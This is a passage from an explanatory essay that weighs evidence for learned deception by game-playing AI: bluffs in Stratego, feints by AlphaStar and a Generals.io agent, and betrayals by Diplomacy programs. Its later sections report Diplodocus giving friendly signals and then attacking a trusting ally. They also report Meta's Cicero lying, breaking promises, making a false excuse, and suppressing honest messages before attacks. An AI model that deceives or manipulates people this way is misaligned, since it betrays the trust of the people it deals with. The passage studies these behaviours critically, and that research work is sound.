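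The match lasted three weeks. Niemeijer was paid more for better results and knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, so he could use the time between games to look for weaknesses. If the games had been independent, a program only as strong as Niemeijer would have done this well less than once in 3,000 matches. They were not independent, since Niemeijer could change his approach, but that should have helped him. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against people attending the 2025 World Championship.

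Training cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices, compared with an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash. Ataraxos also learned entirely by self-play, but unlike DeepNash it searches before each move:

1. A "belief network" suggests possible identities for the opponent's hidden pieces. It learned to do this from self-play games, in which the true identities were available.
2. Ataraxos tries each legal move in several of these imagined positions and plays on for 39 more moves, using its move network for both sides. It runs about 1,000 such trials per turn.
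3. It raises the probability of moves that led to good positions, while staying close to the probabilities the move network gave originally.

Ataraxos therefore explicitly models the opponent's hidden pieces, but it has no similar network for what the opponent believes about Ataraxos's pieces. Its search does simulate an opponent who cannot see those pieces, so a bluff can look good because the simulated opponent responds badly. Pluribus valued its bluffs in a similar way.

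When the search was not required to stay close to the move network's probabilities, Ataraxos's rating fell from 2218 to 1733, well below the 2095 it achieved with no search at all. Sokota and colleagues explain that the search began to exploit peculiarities of the move network that other opponents did not share, so these tricks were of little use against them.

Good bluffing may not require the belief network either. Sokota and colleagues also trained a version for Barrage Stratego, which uses eight pieces per side and, they write, demands more bluffing and more "sandbagging", or hiding one's strength. Before its belief network was ready, they tested the move network alone in 50-game matches against three two-time world champions. It beat all three, though Niemeijer only narrowly, with 26 wins and 21 losses.

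Players who faced Ataraxos in the full game found its pieces hard to identify from their movements. They said it used some bluffs less often than people do, but also used others that people consider far too risky. Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026) quotes Gabriele Farina, one of its developers, as saying that a person may become alarmed when their most valuable piece is exposed, while Ataraxos does not overreact or give away its secrets. These are impressions, and Sokota and colleagues do not identify the risky bluffs or report how often any bluff worked.

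Others could now count the bluffs, because the Ataraxos game archive contains all 20 games against Niemeijer, including the ones that went badly. Counting would show how regular the bluffs were, but not why the program chose them.

Ataraxos is better suited than DeepNash for testing that question, because it recalculates its policy before each move and its code is public. When it chases an 8 with a hidden Scout, researchers could repeat the search with a simulated opponent who has no record of the chase. This opponent still wouldn't know the piece was a Scout, but would have no special reason to think it was the 10. If the chase looked good only against an opponent who had seen it, its value would come from what the chase led that opponent to infer. The move network would first need some training with such records missing, or the simulated opponent might just play badly.

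## How good the evidence for AlphaStar's feints is

In StarCraft II, most of the enemy's units are out of view, but those in view are easy to identify, whereas a Stratego player can see where the enemy's pieces are but not what they are. Park and colleagues count feints by AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, among their examples of learned deception, but the evidence for them is much weaker than the evidence for bluffs in poker and Stratego.

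### What a feint involves in StarCraft II

Two players each start with a few workers, who gather resources for buildings, more workers and an army. Each player controls one of three races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg, which have different units. Both players act continuously rather than in turns, sometimes for up to an hour.

To see into the parts of the map hidden by the "fog of war", players scout, which means sending a unit to look at what the opponent is building and where the opponent's army is. A feint takes advantage of the gaps in what they find:

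1. A force moves towards a target that it will not seriously attack, in a place where the opponent can see it.
2. The opponent sends defenders to that target.
3. Another force, hidden by the fog, attacks a place that the defenders have left.

The first force can mislead the opponent only if the opponent sees it. A group that marches about in the fog unnoticed deceives nobody.

Attacking in two places can also work without deception. A human defender can look at only one part of the map at a time and give a limited number of commands, so he may lose one battle while managing the other even if he knows both attacks are real. In that case the first attack takes up his attention without giving him a false belief, though a spectator might still call it a diversion.

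### How AlphaStar learned

AlphaStar is a neural network that receives information about the units it can see and produces commands. DeepMind's post *AlphaStar* (24 January 2019) describes two stages of training. The network first learned to imitate people, using anonymised replays released by Blizzard, the game's maker. With this training alone, it beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent 95% of the time.

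Copies of this network then played one another in what DeepMind calls a league. The developers regularly froze existing agents, kept them as opponents, and branched off new agents that kept learning from their wins and losses. The frozen agents were meant to stop the learners from forgetting how to beat older strategies, which is one reason ordinary self-play can cycle through the same strategies. The league ran for 14 days, and each agent played the equivalent of up to 200 years of StarCraft.

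Agents in the league had different objectives. One might train to beat a particular rival, and another to beat many rivals while building more of a certain unit. A second DeepMind post with the same main title, *AlphaStar* (30 October 2019), describes a sharper division between "main agents", which tried to beat everyone, and "exploiters", which tried to expose the main agents' flaws, even if their methods would have failed against anyone else. DeepMind compares the exploiters to a friend who helps a player practise by attacking his weak points.

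Such a league could teach feints. If a main agent sends its whole army home whenever an enemy appears near its base, an exploiter could threaten the base with two units and attack elsewhere with the rest. The main agent would keep losing until it learned to send home only as many defenders as it needed. The league therefore also teaches agents to resist feints, and a feint stays useful only while some opponents still fall for it. Other tricks did disappear this way. Early in the January league, agents favoured quick attacks with Dark Templar, units that opponents cannot see without a way to detect them, but they gave up these risky attacks as training went on.

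Human play influenced the October version throughout its training. AlphaStar had up to 10^26 possible actions at each step, and DeepMind writes that a system with no prior knowledge would have had almost no chance of finding successful strategies. Imitating human play first gave AlphaStar a policy better than 84% of active players. During self-play, the developers kept biasing the agents' exploration towards human strategies.

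### Two versions, neither shown to be superhuman

| | January 2019 | October 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Races | Protoss against Protoss | All three |
| View of the map | All visible units at once | One screen at a time |
| Opponents | Two professionals | Players on the public server, Battle.net |
| Result | Won 10–0; a later prototype lost one game | Ranked above 99.8% of active players |

DeepMind held the first ten games in private. According to AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, AlphaStar beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0 on 12 December 2018 and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 a week later. TLO specialised in Zerg but had to play Protoss. Irpan (2019), a machine-learning researcher who followed professional StarCraft, says all the games used one map.

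DeepMind also drew a different agent from the league for each game. IEEE Spectrum's *DeepMind’s AI Shows Itself to Be a World-Beating World Builder* describes how TLO adjusted to the first agent's favourite moves, then faced agents with other tendencies. If he expected the same style again, he was wrong because DeepMind had switched agents, not because an agent had tricked him.

The January agents averaged about 280 actions per minute, fewer than either professional, though DeepMind later added that the agents sometimes acted faster than both men in bursts. The agents also did not have to move a camera around the map. DeepMind then spent seven days training a prototype that did have to use the camera, and MaNa beat it in a live exhibition game.

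The October version had to use the camera, and DeepMind limited it to 22 actions every five seconds. It played anonymously and reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three races. Garisto (2019) reports that it won 61 of 90 games against high-ranking players but could not beat the best player. Dave Churchill, an AI researcher at Memorial University of Newfoundland, told Garisto that it was "not yet even close to playing at a world champion level". Jon Dodge, another AI researcher, thought it was essentially superhuman. The record supports Churchill, because a superhuman player should beat the best humans, and neither version did so under conditions like those human players face.

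### Where the claim comes from

Park and colleagues describe the feints in two ways. In their summary, AlphaStar pretends to move troops in one direction while "secretly planning" an attack elsewhere. In the main text, it sends forces to an area as a distraction, with no intention of attacking there. Only the first description requires an attack elsewhere. Both refer to plans or intentions, although Park and colleagues meant their definition of deception not to depend on them.

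*AI Deception: A Survey of Examples, Risks, and Potential Solutions* says that AlphaStar's "game data demonstrate" that it learned to feint, but the source it cites is a news article, Kelsey Piper's *StarCraft is a deep, complicated war strategy game*, which Vox published on 24 January 2019. The paper does not name a game, an opponent or a moment in a replay.

They also claim that these abilities helped AlphaStar "defeat 99.8% of active human players". That figure belongs to the October version, which DeepMind had not yet made public when Piper's article appeared. DeepMind trained the October league afresh from imitation, without using the January agents, so a feint by a January agent would not show that the October version feinted too. The figure also means that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players, not that it played and defeated them all.

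The wording of Piper's evidence is unconfirmed. A blog post named after the article, *StarCraft is a deep, complicated war strategy game* (pbokelly, 2019), reproduces the article's opening, which covers the game's difficulty and AlphaStar's results but doesn't mention a feint. If Piper described one later in the article, it must have come from the January games or from someone's account of them.

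DeepMind's post from the same day doesn't describe a feint either. The closest example is a strategy in which agents sacrificed two Oracles, a type of flying unit, to disrupt an opponent's workers and economy. Such a raid may also have drawn defenders away from elsewhere, but DeepMind says its purpose was to damage the economy.

The professionals whom DeepMind quotes praised AlphaStar without mentioning feints. TLO said that it turned well-known strategies on their heads. MaNa was impressed by its "advanced moves" and very human style. Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer called the later version's play "unimaginably unusual". TLO told Rock Paper Shotgun that before DeepMind tightened the limits on its actions, AlphaStar often favoured a single type of unit and won with one perfectly executed attack. When it could win that way, it had little need to draw defenders away first.

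Some of the professionals' mistakes may have come from unfamiliarity, since a player who has never met a strategy can put his army in the wrong place without being misled. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1*, the AI researcher Vanessa Volz noted that AlphaStar built unusually large numbers of some units and that its opponents had trouble reacting. She could not tell whether AlphaStar had out-thought them or only surprised them.

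DeepMind released replays of all 11 January games and of the Battle.net games, so people who know StarCraft could check the claim. It is unconfirmed whether those replays show a feint or whether DeepMind's October 2019 Nature paper describes one. Park and colleagues cite the Nature paper for AlphaStar's existence and ranking, but not for its feints.

The claim is still plausible, because human players feint, AlphaStar began by imitating them, and its league training rewarded whatever strategies won. But Park and colleagues' own definition of deception requires a regular pattern, and a single example in a newspaper cannot establish one.

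### What else could look like a feint

Even if a replay showed AlphaStar's army advancing on one base, the opponent rushing to defend it, and AlphaStar then attacking another, AlphaStar might have copied the move from people, since it began by imitating them. *STARDATA* (2017), a paper presenting a large set of StarCraft replays for research, lists hiding one's strategy in the fog of war among the skills at which human professionals are very efficient.

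Researchers could test whether AlphaStar's feints came only from imitation by comparing it with the version trained only by imitation. If both feinted equally often, in the same kinds of position, imitation would be enough to explain the feints. If feints became much more common during league training, winning probably reinforced them. The comparison would be less clear for the October version. Its developers kept biasing it towards human strategies, so a feint could have survived even if it had no effect on the results.

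AlphaStar might also have meant to attack the first base and then given up. TLO praised it for knowing "exactly when to engage or disengage with its opponent", and a player who is good at disengaging will often march towards a base, see too many defenders and turn back. If another part of the army then attacks elsewhere, the sequence looks like a feint to somebody watching.

The order of events would help distinguish an abandoned attack from a planned diversion. In an abandoned attack, the army should turn back after it discovers something, such as a larger defending force, and the second attack should begin only afterwards. In a planned diversion, the second force should already be on its way before the defenders respond to the first. The first force should also be small, because sending most of an army as a decoy leaves little to attack with, whereas a few fast units can attract attention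 and escape.

In a game with so much movement, a retreat and an attack elsewhere are likely to coincide by chance. Suppose, using invented figures, that AlphaStar withdrew a visible force six times per game and that another of its groups was attacking somewhere a fifth of the time for unrelated reasons. The 11 replays from January would then contain about 13 apparent feints, none of them real. Researchers would therefore have to collect every visible advance that ended in a retreat, including those that achieved nothing, and check whether attacks elsewhere were more common after them than at other times.

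If self-play reinforced the diversion because it won games, AlphaStar should send the decoy past enemy scouts more often than through areas the opponent can't see, and drawing defenders towards the decoy should make the real attack more likely to succeed. Diversions should also have become more common at some point during league training, and less common if the other agents learned to ignore them.

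Replays alone could show a regular pattern of this kind, which would be enough for behavioural deception. To find out whether the network chose the decoy for its effect on the defenders, researchers would also need the network itself, so that they could change what the opponent had seen, as in the tests suggested for Stratego. DeepMind had tools that might have helped, such as its visualisation of the second game against MaNa, which shows some of the network's candidate actions and its predicted result. If the predicted chance of winning fell just before the first force turned back, an abandoned attack would be more likely. If it rose as the defenders left the second base, the diversion would look more deliberate.

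### AlphaStar drawn out of position

The best-known diversion in these matches was MaNa's, in the exhibition game he won. He repeatedly flew a warp prism, a transport that can drop soldiers and pick them up, to the edge of AlphaStar's base. Each time, AlphaStar's army turned back to defend, then set out again when the transport withdrew. This gave MaNa time to build the army that beat AlphaStar.

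A few days later, in the MetaFilter forum discussion *Do you want Skynets?*, Balna Watya (2019) took comfort that the programs could not handle this kind of harassment, and imagined future resistance fighters using helicopters that only pretend to land. A forum joke is weak evidence, but DeepMind published a video of the game, so anyone can count the two armies' movements.

MaNa's manoeuvre was not a pure feint, because the soldiers in the transport could have done real damage if AlphaStar had ignored them. AlphaStar's error was to respond with far too many units. This probably didn't require a false belief about where the soldiers were, since AlphaStar could see the transport. It may simply have learned a poor response to that kind of threat. A feint by AlphaStar would be hard to judge for the same reason, because a defender who moves too many units to one place may have misjudged the size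 of the threat, misjudged its purpose, or just reacted badly.

The loss also suggests that the league's agents rarely used low-risk threats to pull armies back and forth, or at least rarely did so with transports. The prototype trained against those agents, so if many of them had used such threats, it should have learned to cope. This evidence is weak, because the prototype had trained for only seven days and because a program can learn to make a threat without learning to answer it.

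Other losses had different causes. *AlphaStar (software)*, an encyclopedia article, quotes the professional Raza "RazerBlader" Sekha on a game that the later version lost to an unusual army of only flying units. In that game, AlphaStar failed to adapt to an army that was in plain view.

### The Generals.io agent

Generals.io is a much simpler war game played in a web browser, and the agent described in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) has a better claim to be superhuman than AlphaStar did. In the game the paper describes, two players start from bases called generals, hidden from each other on a grid of up to 23 by 23 squares. They expand their territory, gather armies, and win by capturing the other's general. Each player can see only the squares they own and those directly around them. A public scoreboard shows each player's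 total land and soldiers, so a player can hide where an army is but not the combined size of their armies.

The agent learned without human games or a league. It played against its current self and received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The developers first put the two generals only a few squares apart, because an untrained agent almost never finds a distant general by accident, then moved them further apart in stages. The final training run took seven days on four graphics processors.

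From April to June 2026, the agent played 1,147 rated games on the public ladder and won 82.5% of them. It was first in all ten weekly standings that overlapped this period. Including a few later games, it beat Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever, by 189 games to 67, and shimatetsu by 32 to 18. The result against shimatetsu is less certain, because two equally good players would produce a score at least that favourable to the agent about 3% of the time. Still, unlike AlphaStar, this agent beat the strongest humans in its game at the game's normal pace.

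Straka and colleagues write that "feints toward one flank can mask a real attack elsewhere", and that an army can travel through the fog and attack an undefended general from behind. This passage describes what the rules of the game make possible. They do not report any feints by their agent or name a replay that contains one. The agent's win record doesn't show that it feints either, because a player can also win by expanding faster or timing attacks better.

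Straka and colleagues looked inside the agent's network for signs that it tracks hidden information. One of its 56 attention heads (parts of the network that pick out which inputs to use) concentrated on the area where the opponent's general was likely to be. After the two sides had met, but before the agent had found the general, this head focused most strongly on the correct three-by-three block of squares on 32% of turns, compared with 1.6% for a random guess. They caution that this does not show that the agent used the head to choose its moves. Even if the agent did use it this way, the head would track where the opponent is, as Ataraxos's belief network does, not what the opponent believes about the agent's position.

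One of the agent's inputs could help with that. According to the paper's account of the agent's memory, this input marks the squares next to any enemy territory the agent has seen. Players can see the squares around their own territory, so the opponent could see these squares at the time. The agent could in principle learn to show one army there and keep another away, but nobody has reported testing whether it does.

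Feints would be easier to test for in Straka and colleagues' agent than in AlphaStar. The agent trained without human games, so it can't have copied any feints from people. A player can also move only one army per turn, so moving a decoy delays the real attack. If the agent regularly moved small armies up to the border and back without gaining land, and did so mostly where the opponent could see them, those moves would be hard to explain as wasted effort by such a strong player. Straka and colleagues have released the replays of the rated games, the simulator and the training code.

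They also played 23 games against zero v3, an earlier program by Straka and Schmid that started by imitating expert players, and won 22 of them. Counting each side's feints in those games would give some indication of how much a program's misdirection depends on first imitating people.

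## Alliance and betrayal in Diplomacy without messages

In Diplomacy, unlike the games discussed so far, every player can see the whole board. Players have to guess only what the others will do next, so deceiving a neighbour means misleading them about one's intentions. In the no-press version, also known as Gunboat, players may not send messages, so they can win a neighbour's trust only through the orders they give their units.

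### Why players need allies

The board is a map of Europe divided into 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centres. Each of the seven powers starts with three or four centres and one unit for each. A power that captures centres can build more units, and the first to hold 18 centres wins. Each turn, every player secretly writes an order for each of their units, and then all the orders are revealed at once.

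All units are equally strong, and only one can occupy a province. Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, give an example in which France wants to enter Burgundy:

1. France orders its unit in Paris to move to Burgundy, and Germany orders its unit in Munich to do the same. Neither gets in.
2. If France also orders its unit in Marseille to support the move, it has the strength of two units against one and takes Burgundy.
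3. If Italy attacks Marseille from Piedmont on the same turn, it cuts off that support. The two sides are equal again, and neither gets in.

Germany cannot keep France out without Italy's help, and it must write its orders before knowing whether Italy will help. The same is true all over the board, so players have to form alliances to make progress. But only one power can reach 18 centres, so an ally is also a future obstacle.

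Many games end in a draw. Researchers usually then give each player a share of the points based on the square of the number of centres they hold:

score = (own centres)² / (sum of every player's centres squared)

Suppose four powers survive with 12, 10, 8 and 4 centres. The leader scores 144/324, or 44%. If the leader takes one centre from the second power on the last turn, its score rises to 169/330, or 51%. An ally's centres can be the easiest to take, because allies often leave their shared border lightly guarded.

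### Orders as signals

Players who cannot talk use their orders to communicate. Paquette, Lu and colleagues explain in *No Press Diplomacy* (2019) that a player can declare war by placing units in threatening positions, or propose an alliance by supporting a neighbour's unit. Under some versions of the rules, players can also submit impossible orders as messages. For example, Russia can suggest that France attack England by ordering an army in St Petersburg to support a move from Paris to London.

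A unit can also support a neighbour's unit in holding its province, which makes that unit harder to dislodge. If nobody is threatening the unit, this support has no tactical effect, but the neighbour may take it as an offer of friendship. The player gives up almost nothing by offering it when the supporting unit has no better use, and it does not commit the player to anything.

The choice of which units to build is a signal that is harder to reverse. Fleets can only enter seas and coastal provinces, so a power that builds them is less of a threat to neighbours whose centres lie inland, and it cannot quickly replace them with armies.

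Both signals can mislead without stating anything, like the householder's packed bag in the earlier example.

### From imitating people to searching ahead

Paquette and colleagues trained a neural network called DipNet on more than 150,000 games to imitate human players. DipNet receives the current board and the orders from the last round of moves. These orders help to show who is allied with whom, and the team found that one round was enough for this.

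Paquette and colleagues note that people playing Diplomacy sometimes betray their allies unwisely or out of revenge. A network that learns to predict human orders also learns something about when people betray one another. As with AlphaStar's feints, a betrayal by a program first trained on human games may come partly from imitation.

DipNet's developers also tried to improve it by self-play, with little success. Anthony and colleagues at DeepMind used a different procedure, in which the program samples some promising sets of orders, estimates how well each would do against orders sampled for the other players, and chooses the best. The DeepMind team then trains a new network to imitate these choices and repeats the process. In some versions, the program responds to a mixture of all its earlier networks, to avoid cycling between strategies.

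SearchBot applied the poker programs' methods to Diplomacy. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, first trained a network on about 46,000 human games. On each turn, SearchBot takes the sets of orders to which this network gives the highest probability for each power, and uses regrets to find a rough equilibrium among them. It assumes everyone will play like the human-trained network from the next turn on.

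SearchBot played 116 anonymous games against people on webdiplomacy.net and scored an average of 26.6%, compared with an equal share of one-seventh, or 14.3%. It ranked 17th of 901 players. Two leading human players each played against six copies of SearchBot at a time to look for weaknesses, and averaged 5.7% over 35 games.

SearchBot's games also show that an attack on an ally can simply be a mistake. When one power was about to win unless the others united against it, SearchBot sometimes kept attacking the players whose help it needed. Gray and colleagues found that in some of these situations, none of the orders it was considering could have prevented the loss. They also suggest that it was poor at predicting how others would respond to an attack, because its network received only the board and the most recent orders.

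### Why DORA's conventions failed among people

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained DORA without any human games, using self-play with a search for an equilibrium on every turn. They first tried the method on a two-player version, France against Austria, where it scored 87% over 26 games against leading human players, or 78% after an adjustment for luck.

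With seven players, the results depended on who the other players were. One SearchBot playing against six copies of DORA scored 1.1%, while one DORA playing against six SearchBots scored 11.0%. Both scores are below an equal share, which would be about 14.3%.

Bakhtin and colleagues think DORA had learned an equilibrium very different from the one people play. Suppose France and England both want to drive Germany out of Belgium. France can attack with England's support, or England with France's, and either works well if both players expect it. If both attack, they block each other, and if both offer support, nobody moves. A support order has to match the supported move exactly, so two skilled players with different habits can fail completely.

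Programs that always play together can settle on any of these habits, and the two-player guarantee does not apply here. Two separately trained versions of DORA also cooperated poorly, each scoring only 3% to 8% when it played alone against six copies of the other.

Starting from human play did not fully solve the problem. Bakhtin and colleagues trained another program by starting with networks based on human games and improving them through self-play. It scored 36.3% against six SearchBots, but only 3.2% against six copies of DORA. In later experiments, a program's orders became less and less like people's as self-play continued with nothing keeping it close to human play.

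DORA's habits also made it a poor judge of when to fight. Three Diplomacy experts later reviewed some of its games against people without knowing which program they were watching. One described a game in which DORA, playing France, attacked Italy, its only ally. The expert considered this an egregious strategic error, though it might have looked like treachery to Italy's player. In another game, as Turkey, DORA repeatedly seemed to play as if Russia would not attack. The same expert thought that it did not allow for vindictiveness. A second expert said that it attacked too many people at once without considering that they would turn against it.

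### How Diplodocus stays near human play

The next program, Diplodocus, was designed to cooperate with people as well as to win. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, trained it by self-play but kept a network that imitates human players as a fixed point of reference. For a single decision, the rule that combines the two is:

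probability of an action ∝ human frequency × exp(value / λ)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The human frequency is the imitation network's estimate of how often people would choose the action. The value is the final score, from 0 to 1, that the program predicts if it takes the action. The number λ (lambda) sets how much weight human habits get. When λ is large, the program plays much like a person, and when it is small, the program nearly always chooses the action with the highest predicted score.

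The rule maximizes the expected score minus a penalty for departing from human play, where λ sets the size of the penalty. DeepNash's training used a similar penalty, but its reference policy changed after each round, while Diplodocus always uses the same human-trained network as its reference.

In an invented case, people attack an ally 10% of the time and keep the peace 90% of the time, and attacking would raise the expected score by 0.1. Only the difference in value matters, so we can set the value of peace to 0.

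- **λ = 0.1.** The attack gets a weight of 0.1 × exp(1), or 0.27, and peace gets 0.9. The program attacks 0.27/1.17 of the time, or about 23%.
- **λ = 0.01.** The attack gets a weight of 0.1 × exp(10), or about 2,203, and peace still gets 0.9. The program attacks over 99.9% of the time.

Diplodocus chooses its own orders with λ = 0.0001, except on the first turn, when it uses 0.01 to make its openings more varied and more like people's. At 0.0001, the 10% frequency has little effect on its choice. It becomes more likely to attack than not once attacking is worth about 0.0002 more than peace, or 0.02 percentage points of the final score.

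Human play therefore affects Diplodocus mostly through its expectations about the other players. Each turn, it considers up to 30 likely sets of orders for each power and searches for a set of policies that fit together. The search gives each power a λ chosen at random from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, so some of the imagined players follow human habits closely while others pursue their own advantage more directly. A second network, trained through self-play among players that varied in much the same way, estimates how good the resulting positions are.

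This lets Diplodocus offer support where a person would expect it and predict when a person is likely to offer support in return. It does not make Diplodocus as reluctant as a person to attack an ally.

### The 200-game tournament

Bakhtin and colleagues tested four programs in a tournament with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each of the 200 games had one program and six people. The people knew that a program was playing but not which power it controlled. Two programs were versions of Diplodocus. Diplodocus-High was trained with values of λ that kept the simulated players closer to human habits, while Diplodocus-Low's training also included players with a very small λ. The other two were DORA and BRBot, and BRBot had learned to score as highly as possible against players that imitate people.

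The organisers ranked the 43 participants who played at least five games by Elo rating, a measure of strength that here also allowed for the quality of the opposition and the advantage of some starting powers. The results included:

| Player | Games | Average score | Standard error | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% | 4% | 1 |
| Highest-ranked human | 13 | 25% | 6% | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26% | 4% | 3 |
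| BRBot | 50 | 23% | 4% | 6 |
| DORA | 50 | 13% | 3% | 32 |

Both versions of Diplodocus had a higher average score than anyone who played more than two games. One person averaged 35% over two games, and another scored 29% in their only game. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the margins of error are too large to show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, or even clearly better than BRBot. A contractor also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early. The evidence does show that Diplodocus could compete with expert players, and that DORA did only about as well as an average participant.

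Two of the tournament's rules affected the consequences of betrayal. The players were anonymous, so a program that betrayed someone did not carry a bad reputation into its next game. But each game ended at random, with a 20% chance per game year from 1909 to 1912 and a 40% chance per year after that. A player therefore could not wait for a known last turn to attack an ally without risking revenge.

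The scores do not measure how often any program turned on an ally. The three experts' reviews give some indication. Each expert reviewed seven games by each program without knowing which program it was. One thought BRBot was "hyperactively" signalling friendship to everyone, which he found "a little duplicitous", especially as it would still attack when it had an opportunity. If that is right, BRBot may have learned that friendly orders make human-like players easier to exploit. However, the other two experts thought many of its support orders were random or nonsensical, and a program that supports everyone at random would also attack some of the players it had supported.

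All three experts chose one of the versions of Diplodocus as the program they would most like to cooperate with.

### Markus Zijlstra's account

The most detailed report of a betrayal comes from Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, Meta's language-using Diplomacy program. Dharna and colleagues include it in their collection of anecdotes. In the game, Diplodocus played Italy and Zijlstra played its neighbour, Austria.

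Early in the game, Diplodocus moved a unit into one of Austria's home centres, which Gunboat players often regard as an act of war. It then seemed to make amends by building two fleets. Zijlstra took this as a sign that it wanted to work with him, presumably because two of Austria's three home centres are inland, out of reach of fleets. Diplodocus also repeatedly supported his units in holding their positions. These orders had no tactical purpose, but to Zijlstra they seemed to be "stating 'I want to work with you'".

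The human player began to cooperate and left himself slightly exposed to an Italian attack. He says Diplodocus then "immediately launched a crippling attack on me".

This was a betrayal in the sense used here because Diplodocus attacked a partner who was relying on it. Unlike an agent that has signed a formal agreement, it had promised him nothing. Zijlstra misjudged its intentions, which he had to infer from its orders.

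Another of Zijlstra's observations shows that the program's signals could also be reliable. When Diplodocus played Germany, usually an army-based power, it often built mainly fleets at the start and concentrated on Scandinavia, which left its western border weak. Most French players could have attacked but did not, because they thought a Germany with so many fleets was no threat to them. They were largely right, because the fleets made it harder for Germany to attack France. Zijlstra says he has adopted a milder version of this strategy but finds the full version uncomfortably risky.

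His account of the Italian game is a recollection, and he does not identify the game or the version of Diplodocus. He remembered it because it was striking, so it doesn't show how often such things happened. His expertise makes him a good judge of whether a support order had any tactical use. He could also report what he believed when he lowered his guard, so his account is better evidence of a false belief than Loeliger's silent fold against Pluribus. But he could only guess at why Diplodocus had given those orders.

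### A planned trap or a new choice each turn

Diplodocus may have supported Austria's units so that Zijlstra would lower his guard and it could attack him. Or it may have made a new choice every turn, with friendly orders having the highest expected score while Austria was well defended, and an attack having the highest once Austria was exposed. Both explanations fit the moves Zijlstra describes.

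The way Diplodocus searches makes an ordinary trap unlikely. It searches only one turn ahead, then uses its network to estimate how good the resulting position is. On the next turn, it starts again from the board and the recent orders. It has no record of why it gave its earlier orders, so it could not plan one year to attack Austria the next and then carry out the plan.

The opening of the game also fits this explanation, since a player setting a trap would probably not start by alarming Austria with a move into its home territory. One of the experts who reviewed the tournament games praised Diplodocus-Low's ability to cooperate, but complained that it seemed to "reassess alliances every turn". As a result, it sometimes lost the benefits of its own friendly signals. Andrew Goff, a three-time world champion, saw something similar in a game where SearchBot, playing Italy, repeatedly switched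 between attacking Austria and holding off.

A program that looks only one turn ahead can still learn that friendly signals bring gains later. The network that evaluates positions learned from many self-play games. If useless supports were often followed by a neighbour relaxing and then by a successful attack, the network could have learned to give a higher value to positions that follow such a support. The search would then choose the support partly because attacks tended to come later, and Diplodocus would have trapped Zijlstra without planning to.

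Another difference from Pluribus is that the players simulated in Diplodocus's search do not know which λ it uses, whereas Pluribus's simulated opponents responded to its actual policy. Bakhtin and colleagues say this is meant to reflect that real players do not know what kind of player they are facing.

If attacking an ally in the earlier invented case were worth only 0.001 more than peace, a player would attack about 10%, 11%, 23% or over 99.9% of the time under the four possible values of λ, from largest to smallest. The imagined ally cannot tell which λ the player uses, so it responds as though the chance of an attack were the average, 36%. Diplodocus uses the smallest λ, so it would attack almost every time. Its calculation therefore assumes that other players underestimate how likely it is to attack.

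Friendly orders could make the imagined players underestimate the risk of attack even further. The imitation network takes the most recent orders as input, and people who have just supported a neighbour are presumably less likely to attack them on the next turn. After a useless support, the imagined Austria would then expect an attack less often and leave more of its territory unguarded. Nobody has reported testing this, but researchers could easily do so by giving the network the same board with and without the support among the recent orders and comparing its predictions.

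This comes closer to representing a false belief than anything in the poker programs. It is still not strategic deception, because the gap between expectation and reality is a fixed assumption about all other players. Diplodocus does not work out what Zijlstra in particular believes or how to change his mind.

The program's short memory may also make betrayal seem less risky than it is. A person can stay angry about an attack for the rest of the game. The simulated players in Diplodocus's training had access only to the board and the recent orders, so they could not hold a grudge for long. When Diplodocus attacked Zijlstra, it may have underestimated how long he would want revenge. Human-like play in its training would have only partly corrected this, since the imitation network has the same short memory.

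Even if the supports were chosen for their effect on Zijlstra, they may have had a different purpose. Italy also benefits if Austria simply leaves it alone. To apply the test for intention, researchers would need to guarantee each outcome separately in many similar positions and retrain the program in each altered game:

- **Guarantee that Austria will not attack.** If the useless supports disappear, Diplodocus was probably giving them to secure peace, and its later attack was opportunistic.
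- **Guarantee that Austria will leave itself exposed.** If the supports disappear only in this case, Diplodocus was probably giving them to create an opening for its attack.

A simpler check would be to count how often Diplodocus attacked a neighbour after giving it a useless support, and how soon. If Diplodocus almost always left the neighbour alone for several years, Zijlstra's trust was reasonable and he was unlucky. If it usually attacked as soon as the neighbour was exposed, the signal regularly produced false beliefs that helped Diplodocus win, and the pattern would count as behavioural deception.

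The present evidence suggests that the attack is better explained by the AI reconsidering its choice every turn. The support orders are harder to explain, because training may have favoured them for the peace they brought, the openings they created, or both.

### Cicero and the addition of language

Cicero, which Meta introduced in the same year as Diplodocus, played the full game, in which players negotiate before each turn. Its developers designed its messages to match the moves it was planning, and Zijlstra says this made strategic sense, since a player who lies often soon loses everyone's trust. Park and colleagues nevertheless found lies and broken promises in its games. As France, it agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea against England, then assured England that it would defend England there. As Austria, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. After a ten-minute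 outage, it told another player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. According to Zijlstra, Cicero could also mislead people by saying nothing. When it was about to attack someone, the messages it generated were honest about the attack, and a filter that checked whether each message would help its position rejected all of them. The victim heard nothing until afterwards, when Cicero would often apologise for not having seen their message in time. Zijlstra thinks it picked up this excuse from human players, and the excuse often worked, at least the first time. Cicero's false promises are fairly easy to identify because its messages can be compared with the moves it was planning when it sent them, whereas a useless support from Diplodocus contains no claim to check.

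## Diplomacy agents that break formal agreements

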